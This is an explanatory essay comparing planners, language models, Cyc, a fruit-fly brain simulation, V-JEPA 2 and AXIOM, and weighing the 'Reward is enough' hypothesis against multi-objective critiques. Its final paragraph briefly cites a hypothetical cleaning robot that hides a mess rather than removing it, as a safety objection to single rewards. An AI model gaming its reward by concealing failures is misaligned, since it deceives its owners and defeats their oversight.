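Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead of 11 problems is small enough that another set of 360 problems could reverse it. Results also differed widely between domains. Gemini solved 44 of the 45 Childsnack problems, where the best planner solved 31, but only 16 of the 45 rover problems, where LAMA solved 34. Language models did especially well where a plan repeats a pattern of actions many times. The newest model in the comparison dates from early 2026, so later ones may well do better.

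The scrambled problems were meant to test reasoning without familiar words, but Gemini's written reasoning showed that it often recognised a problem anyway. For instance, it identified the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban from the structure of the rules. It regularly recognised four of the eight fields and never the other four. Recognition doesn't seem to explain its success, however, because scrambling reduced the number of problems it solved by seven in each group of four fields.

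The planners had far fewer resources. Each ran on a single processor core with 8 gigabytes of memory for at most 30 minutes, and often finished within seconds. DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 gigabytes of graphics memory. Planners also keep a decisive advantage at finding the shortest plan rather than any plan that works.

Judged by results, the best planners and the best language models are about equally intelligent on these problems, although the planners had learned nothing and the models had trained on vast amounts of text. This is good evidence that competent planning does not always require learning. It is weaker evidence that intelligence does not require learning, because someone had already turned each problem into a complete and correct list of objects, actions and effects, and producing that list is often the hard part.

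### Writing down common sense

A planner can't detect that its description of the world is incomplete. If the description omits fuel, a plan can be correct according to that description and still fail because the truck runs out. One could add fuel, then flat tyres, then drivers' need for sleep, but it isn't obvious when the description would be complete.

The largest attempt to find out was Cyc, which the computer scientist Douglas Lenat started in 1984. He wanted to give a machine common sense by having people write it down in formal logic, for example that a person can't be in two places at once. He expected the machine to learn the rest by reading and asking questions once it had enough of these facts.

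In one well-known case, Cyc processed a story about a man named Fred shaving with an electric razor. It had a rule that people don't contain electrical parts, but it treated "Fred while shaving" as a single thing that included the razor. So it asked whether Fred was still a person while he was shaving. The logic was correct, and detecting the conflict was useful. But a child would never need to ask, and someone had to answer the question and adjust the rules.

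In 1986 Lenat estimated that Cyc would take about 250,000 rules and 350 person-years. By the late 2010s it had about 25 million rules and facts and had taken well over 1,000 person-years. It had some commercial uses, such as answering complicated questions about hospital records, but it never became able to acquire most of its knowledge by itself.

Hand-written common sense may still be possible, since Cyc had one leader and one main approach, and outsiders could test it only to a limited extent. Slow reasoning may have held it back as much as missing knowledge. But the estimated number of entries was wrong by a factor of about a hundred, which suggests that people know far more than they can easily list. Language models picked up much of the same everyday knowledge from text without anyone writing it out as rules.

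Language models can also write some of the descriptions that planners need. *An Extensive Evaluation of PDDL Capabilities in off-the-shelf LLMs* (2025) tested twenty language models and found that some could supply missing actions in a PDDL description and help translate problems from ordinary language into the planner's form. The planner still doesn't learn, but the combined system relies on a machine's learning instead of its designers'.

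### A fly's brain without a fly's life

Another way to avoid writing knowledge down is to copy it from an animal. In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (2024), Shiu, Sterne and colleagues simulated the central brain of an adult fruit fly, which has more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million connections. They built the simulation, without training it, from a wiring diagram that other researchers had reconstructed from electron microscope images. It used the number of connections between each pair of neurons and a prediction of whether each neuron excites or inhibits others.

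Each neuron has a voltage v, which rests at −52 millivolts and changes according to

rate of change of v = (g − (v + 52)) / 20 ms.

Here g is the input from other neurons, which fades within a few milliseconds. When another neuron fires, each of its connections to the receiving neuron raises or lowers g by 0.275 millivolts. If the receiving neuron's v reaches −45, it fires and v returns to rest. By these equations, a resting neuron fires only if about 160 excitatory connections act on it at once, though fewer are enough if signals keep arriving. The researchers had to set only the 0.275 figure freely, and they took the other numbers from earlier measurements and models.

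The team switched on the fly's sugar-sensing neurons and watched a motor neuron that helps extend the proboscis, its feeding tube. The motor neuron fired in every run. When they shuffled the connection strengths at random, it fired in only one of 100 runs, so the result depended on the actual wiring. Sugar on one side activated the motor neuron on the opposite side more strongly, which fits the way real flies curve the proboscis towards food. Adding a bitter taste suppressed the response.

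The simulation's most impressive prediction was that certain taste neurons, which respond to low concentrations of salt, inhibit feeding, though not enough to stop the response to strong sugar. Nobody expected this, because the neurons had seemed to attract flies. The team then activated them with light in living flies and found the predicted pattern.

Of the 164 predictions that the researchers could test, 91% were consistent with experiment. This figure is high partly because most results in the largest test were negative. In that test, the researchers activated 106 types of neuron in living flies, and only 14 types made the proboscis extend. The simulation was right about 101 of the 106, but someone who always predicted "no" would have been right about 92. Without this test, the simulation's accuracy was 84%, which is still good for a model that had not been fitted to the behaviour.

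Most of the simulation's mistakes had understandable causes. Simulated neurons don't fire without input, so switching on an inhibitory neuron suppresses nothing, and the simulation missed a neuron that probably works by inhibiting another inhibitor. It also leaves out the slower chemical messengers that change how whole circuits behave, direct electrical connections between neurons, differences in neurons' shapes, and internal states such as hunger, so it can't explain why a well-fed fly ignores sugar that a hungry one would eat.

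Shiu and colleagues had similar success with the circuit that makes a fly groom its antennae. Sapkal and colleagues used the same simulation to identify neurons that control walking. But these are short paths from sensation to movement, and nobody has shown that the simulation could control a fly's behavior for a whole day.

Within those limits, fixed wiring can use several tastes at once to determine whether a fly feeds. The simulation never learns, because its connections don't change. But an adult fly has already grown and had experiences, so, as with the foal's gait, we can't tell how much those experiences shaped its wiring.

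### Learning from video

Many systems learn from data but never receive a reward. Meta's V-JEPA 2 first trained on more than a million hours of internet video by predicting hidden parts of it. An encoder turns the video into a list of numbers that summarises its contents, and the network predicts the summary of the missing part rather than every pixel. *World Models* (2026), a survey, explains that this lets a system learn what is predictable and relevant without reconstructing every detail. For example, predicting how a dropped cup will fall matters more than predicting the exact pattern of leaves behind it.

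A network trained only on videos can't predict what its own actions would do. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) describes fixing the encoder and training a second network to address this, using about 62 hours of video of a robot arm and records of its movements. The second network predicts the summary of the next image from the current image and a movement. The videos weren't labelled with the task or whether it succeeded, and they included failed attempts, which are as useful as successful ones for learning what a movement leads to.

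To make the robot do something, the researchers show it a picture of the result they want. The robot then chooses each movement like this:

1. It samples 800 possible movements at random.
2. For each one, it predicts the summary of the image that would follow and measures the distance to the summary of the goal picture.
3. It keeps the movements with the smallest distances, samples 800 new ones around their average, and does this ten times in all.
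4. It carries out the resulting movement, takes a new image and starts again.

This took 16 seconds per movement. The researchers tested the system on arms in two laboratories that didn't appear in the training videos. They compared it with Octo, a network that had learned to imitate human-controlled robots and had also trained on the full collection of arm videos. Each figure below is an average over 20 trials, ten in each laboratory.

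| Task | V-JEPA 2 | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Carry a cup to a position | 75% | 15% |
| Carry a box to a position | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 65% | 10% |

With so few trials, a difference of ten or fifteen points means little. The robot apparently did better at picking up and placing a cup than at just grasping one, even though placing a cup requires grasping it. That may be due to chance or to the extra help the robot got in placing tasks. For those tasks, the researchers had already divided the work into steps by giving the robot three pictures, showing the object in the gripper, near the target and in place.

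Another limit is that the system has to work out from a single camera which way the arm will move. The researchers tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked well. In one example, the best movement was 10 centimetres to one side, but by the system's predictions it was about 5. The system's errors also accumulate when it predicts many steps ahead, so it can't yet plan long tasks without intermediate pictures.

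Still, this system clearly learned to predict without reward and then used its predictions to act. The robot chooses the movement that leaves the smallest distance to the goal picture. One could call that distance a negative reward, but the networks were never trained on it. If the researchers want the cup somewhere else, they only have to take another picture, without any new training.

The training videos also reflect human purposes, because people controlled the arm, usually to pick something up. Sixty-two hours of random arm movements would probably have taught the network much less about cups. The comparison with Octo favours prediction with planning over imitation, at least for these tasks. Because Octo also learned without reward, the comparison doesn't show how either method would do against reinforcement learning.

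### AXIOM and its points

AXIOM is a less clear case. *AXIOM* (2025) presents the system as an alternative to the usual kind of reinforcement learning. The system is based on active inference, the theory in which an agent seeks observations it prefers and information it lacks. It plays simple video games and starts with built-in assumptions, for instance that the picture consists of objects, which usually move smoothly and only occasionally affect each other.

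The model has four parts. One groups pixels into objects, another sorts the objects into types, and a third keeps a collection of simple rules of motion. The fourth selects which rule applies, based on such things as the distance to the nearest object. Suppose a ball is at height 6 and falls by 2 each frame. The falling rule predicts heights of 4, 2 and 0. If there is a paddle at 0, the model switches to a bouncing rule, which reverses the ball's direction, and predicts 2 and 4 next. When no rule fits what happens, the model adds one, and it occasionally merges rules that are nearly the same.

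The researchers tested AXIOM on ten games of their own design, with 10,000 steps of play in each, which is very little for this kind of system. It did better than popular reinforcement learning methods with the same amount of play. But the games contain single-coloured shapes that move along smooth paths and rarely interact, as AXIOM assumes from the start. In Chollet's terms, it had relevant priors that its competitors lacked. A version in which the researchers set by hand how close two objects must be to interact scored higher in most games, but they had to choose that distance separately for each game.

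AXIOM receives the game's points as reward and learns to predict them along with the movements of objects. Unlike the usual methods, it also chooses actions for the information they provide, and it updates its beliefs directly instead of adjusting a neural network by gradient descent. But it still tries actions and comes to favour those that score, which is reinforcement learning in the broad sense. AXIOM is therefore good evidence that built-in assumptions and a world model can speed up learning, but not that intelligence can do without reward.

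### Reinforcement in language models

Language models begin with self-supervised learning on text, which uses no reward, but few of the leading ones stop there. DeepSeek's January 2025 report on its R1 model describes an experiment in which the company applied reinforcement learning to a model trained only to predict text, without giving it any human examples of reasoning. The model was rewarded for correct final answers and for putting them in the right format. Its score on a difficult American mathematics competition for school students rose from about 16% to over 70%.

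Other developers' documents describe similar training. OpenAI wrote in 2024 that its o1 model improved steadily with more reinforcement learning, and in its 2025 documentation for GPT-5 that this model learned to reason the same way. Google's description of Gemini 3 Pro mentions reinforcement learning on multi-step reasoning and mathematical proofs. So the language models that caught up with the planners had all received this kind of training. GPT-5 solved 205 problems and GPT-4.1 solved 20, a difference that Corrêa and colleagues think is likely due to GPT-5's training for problems that require reasoning. But the two models probably differ in other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of that training.

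Developers rarely publish how much of their computing power goes into reinforcement learning. DeepSeek reported in December 2025 that all training of its V3.2 model after the prediction stage (pretraining) had used more than 10% as much computing power as that stage. xAI said in July 2025 that it had run reinforcement learning for Grok 4 on the scale of pretraining. If these figures are typical, reinforcement learning has grown from a small final step into a substantial part of training.

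Reinforcement learning in language models depends heavily on the prediction training that comes first. If a model solves a problem once in ten attempts, it will get about six rewards from 64 attempts, and training can make whatever it did in those six more likely. If it solves the problem only once in a billion attempts, it will almost certainly get no reward and learn nothing. Text supplies most of the knowledge that makes the first successes possible. We therefore can't use today's leading models to show that either prediction or reward is enough on its own.

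### Is reward enough?

*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) proposes that intelligence and all its abilities serve to maximise reward. A squirrel that tries to stay fed has to recognise good nuts, remember where it hid them and mislead other squirrels that might steal them. Nobody needs to set it separate goals for perception, memory and social intelligence. The paper also conjectures that if people build a powerful reinforcement learner and put it in a rich enough environment, it will in practice develop general intelligence.

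The hypothesis is about what abilities are for, and leaves open how an agent gets them. Silver and colleagues accept that a newborn gazelle may have to run from a lion before it has had a chance to learn, and say that an agent that maximises reward will have innate knowledge where it needs it. Deep Blue is therefore consistent with the hypothesis, since everything in it served to win games, but it isn't evidence for the conjecture because it didn't learn.

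Any behaviour fits some reward, and even a brick scores perfectly if it is rewarded for whatever it does. Silver and colleagues acknowledge this and say they are making a stronger claim, that many different rewards would lead to much the same abilities if the world is complicated enough. In their example, an agent gets one point for each round pebble it collects. To collect as many as possible, it might have to understand tides, persuade people to help, invent tools and found a company.

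Herbert Roitblat, in TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021), calls the proposal in *Reward is enough* "so vague as to be almost meaningless" and complains that the paper repeats it instead of offering specific evidence. This is partly fair. The paper argues that an agent that maximises reward must have whatever abilities its environment demands, which is true simply because of what "demands" means. The open question is which environments demand which abilities. Bacteria and squirrels live in the same forest, and selection has rewarded both for reproducing, but only squirrels hide nuts. So a rich environment isn't enough, and the agent's own capacity and starting point matter a great deal.

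Silver and colleagues offer some evidence from AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero. It was rewarded only for the result of the game, but it developed both openings and tactics, which programmers had previously treated as separate problems, for Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi. Silver and colleagues admit that such examples are far narrower than the natural world, and they do not guarantee how fast a learner would succeed. A better test would be to train agents in one complicated simulated world with quite different rewards and see whether they develop the same abilities. *Constitutive Components for Human-Like Autonomous Artificial Intelligence* (2025) supports the hypothesis but adds that a human-like agent needs a minimal set of components, which designers must build in or the agent must learn.

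Silver and colleagues also argue that prediction helps an agent understand its experience but doesn't determine what it should do. V-JEPA 2 supports this, because it needed a picture of the goal and a search before it could move anything. The researchers also say imitation is limited to what the examples contain, so a large dataset of squirrels gathering nuts is unlikely to show how to build a nut harvester. This argument is weaker against systems that plan, because a good enough world model could predict the results of actions that don't appear in its data.

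### One number or several

Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, accept that agents maximise reward but deny that a single number can express it. People and animals have many needs, and the usual way to combine them, a weighted sum, can't produce every reasonable compromise. Suppose a robot can clean at night in three ways:

| Option | Cleanliness | Quiet |
|---|---|---|
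| Vacuum | 10 | 0 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 10 |
| Sweep slowly | 4 | 4 |

If the two weights add up to 1, sweeping always scores 4. One of the other options always scores at least 5, so no choice of weights will make the robot sweep, although many households would prefer it. This is an objection to weighted sums more than to scoring options with a single number, because if the designer multiplies the two values instead, sweeping scores 16 and the others score 0.

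They also mention strict priorities, such as never risking an injury for a cleaner floor. If the robot can remove at most 100 grams of dirt and gets a point per gram, a penalty of 101 points for an injury outweighs anything it could gain by cleaning. This no longer works when the robot has to weigh small risks. A one-in-a-million chance of injury lowers its expected score by only about 0.0001 points, so the robot would accept that risk for a gram of dirt. A higher penalty only reduces the size of the risk it will accept.

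*Agent-centric learning* (2025) cites further work on goals that a reward may be unable to express, including a 2021 study by a group that included Singh and Precup themselves. For example, an owner wants the robot to use the same brush in the kitchen and the bathroom, but doesn't mind whether it is the red or the blue one. Suppose the reward in each room depends only on the brush used there, and that red in both rooms and blue in both rooms each earn 10 in total. The two mixed plans then earn 20 between them, so at least one earns 10 or more. The designer therefore can't make both acceptable plans earn more than both mixed ones.

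A reward that also depends on which brush the robot used earlier solves the problem. Silver and colleagues' framework allows this, because their environment can respond to everything that has happened so far. The result is therefore a warning to designers who use simple rewards, but it doesn't refute the hypothesis.

Vamplew and colleagues make the more practical argument that keeping separate records of its rewards helps a robot adapt to change. A robot that receives only the total of its points for cleanliness and quiet can't tell how many it earned for each. If its owner buys earplugs and stops caring about noise, it has to learn again from new totals, whereas a robot with separate records can change its behaviour the same night. They also point out that although evolution may have a single measure of success, reproduction, the animals it produced seek food, water and company and avoid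 pain, often without any idea of reproduction. Pain requires an immediate response, while hunger can wait for hours or days.

An agent with several needs can still use a single number to choose an action. The best mechanism in Tyrrell's simulated animal kept the needs separate but added up their effects on each possible action. An agent can do only one thing at a time with its body, so it has to rank its options somehow. It seems sensible to keep the signals separate for learning and combine them for acting. Chen agrees that a single number can't match the complexity of human motives, but warns that rewards with several parts are complicated to design and that each type has its own problems.

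Vamplew and colleagues also object that an agent with a single reward may be unsafe, because it may pursue that reward in ways its designers never wanted. *Agent-centric learning* gives the example of a cleaning robot that hides a mess instead of removing it. This risk is a good reason to be careful about building such agents, but it is a weak objection to the claim that reward is enough for intelligence, because the robot needs some intelligence to work out what its owner won't find.
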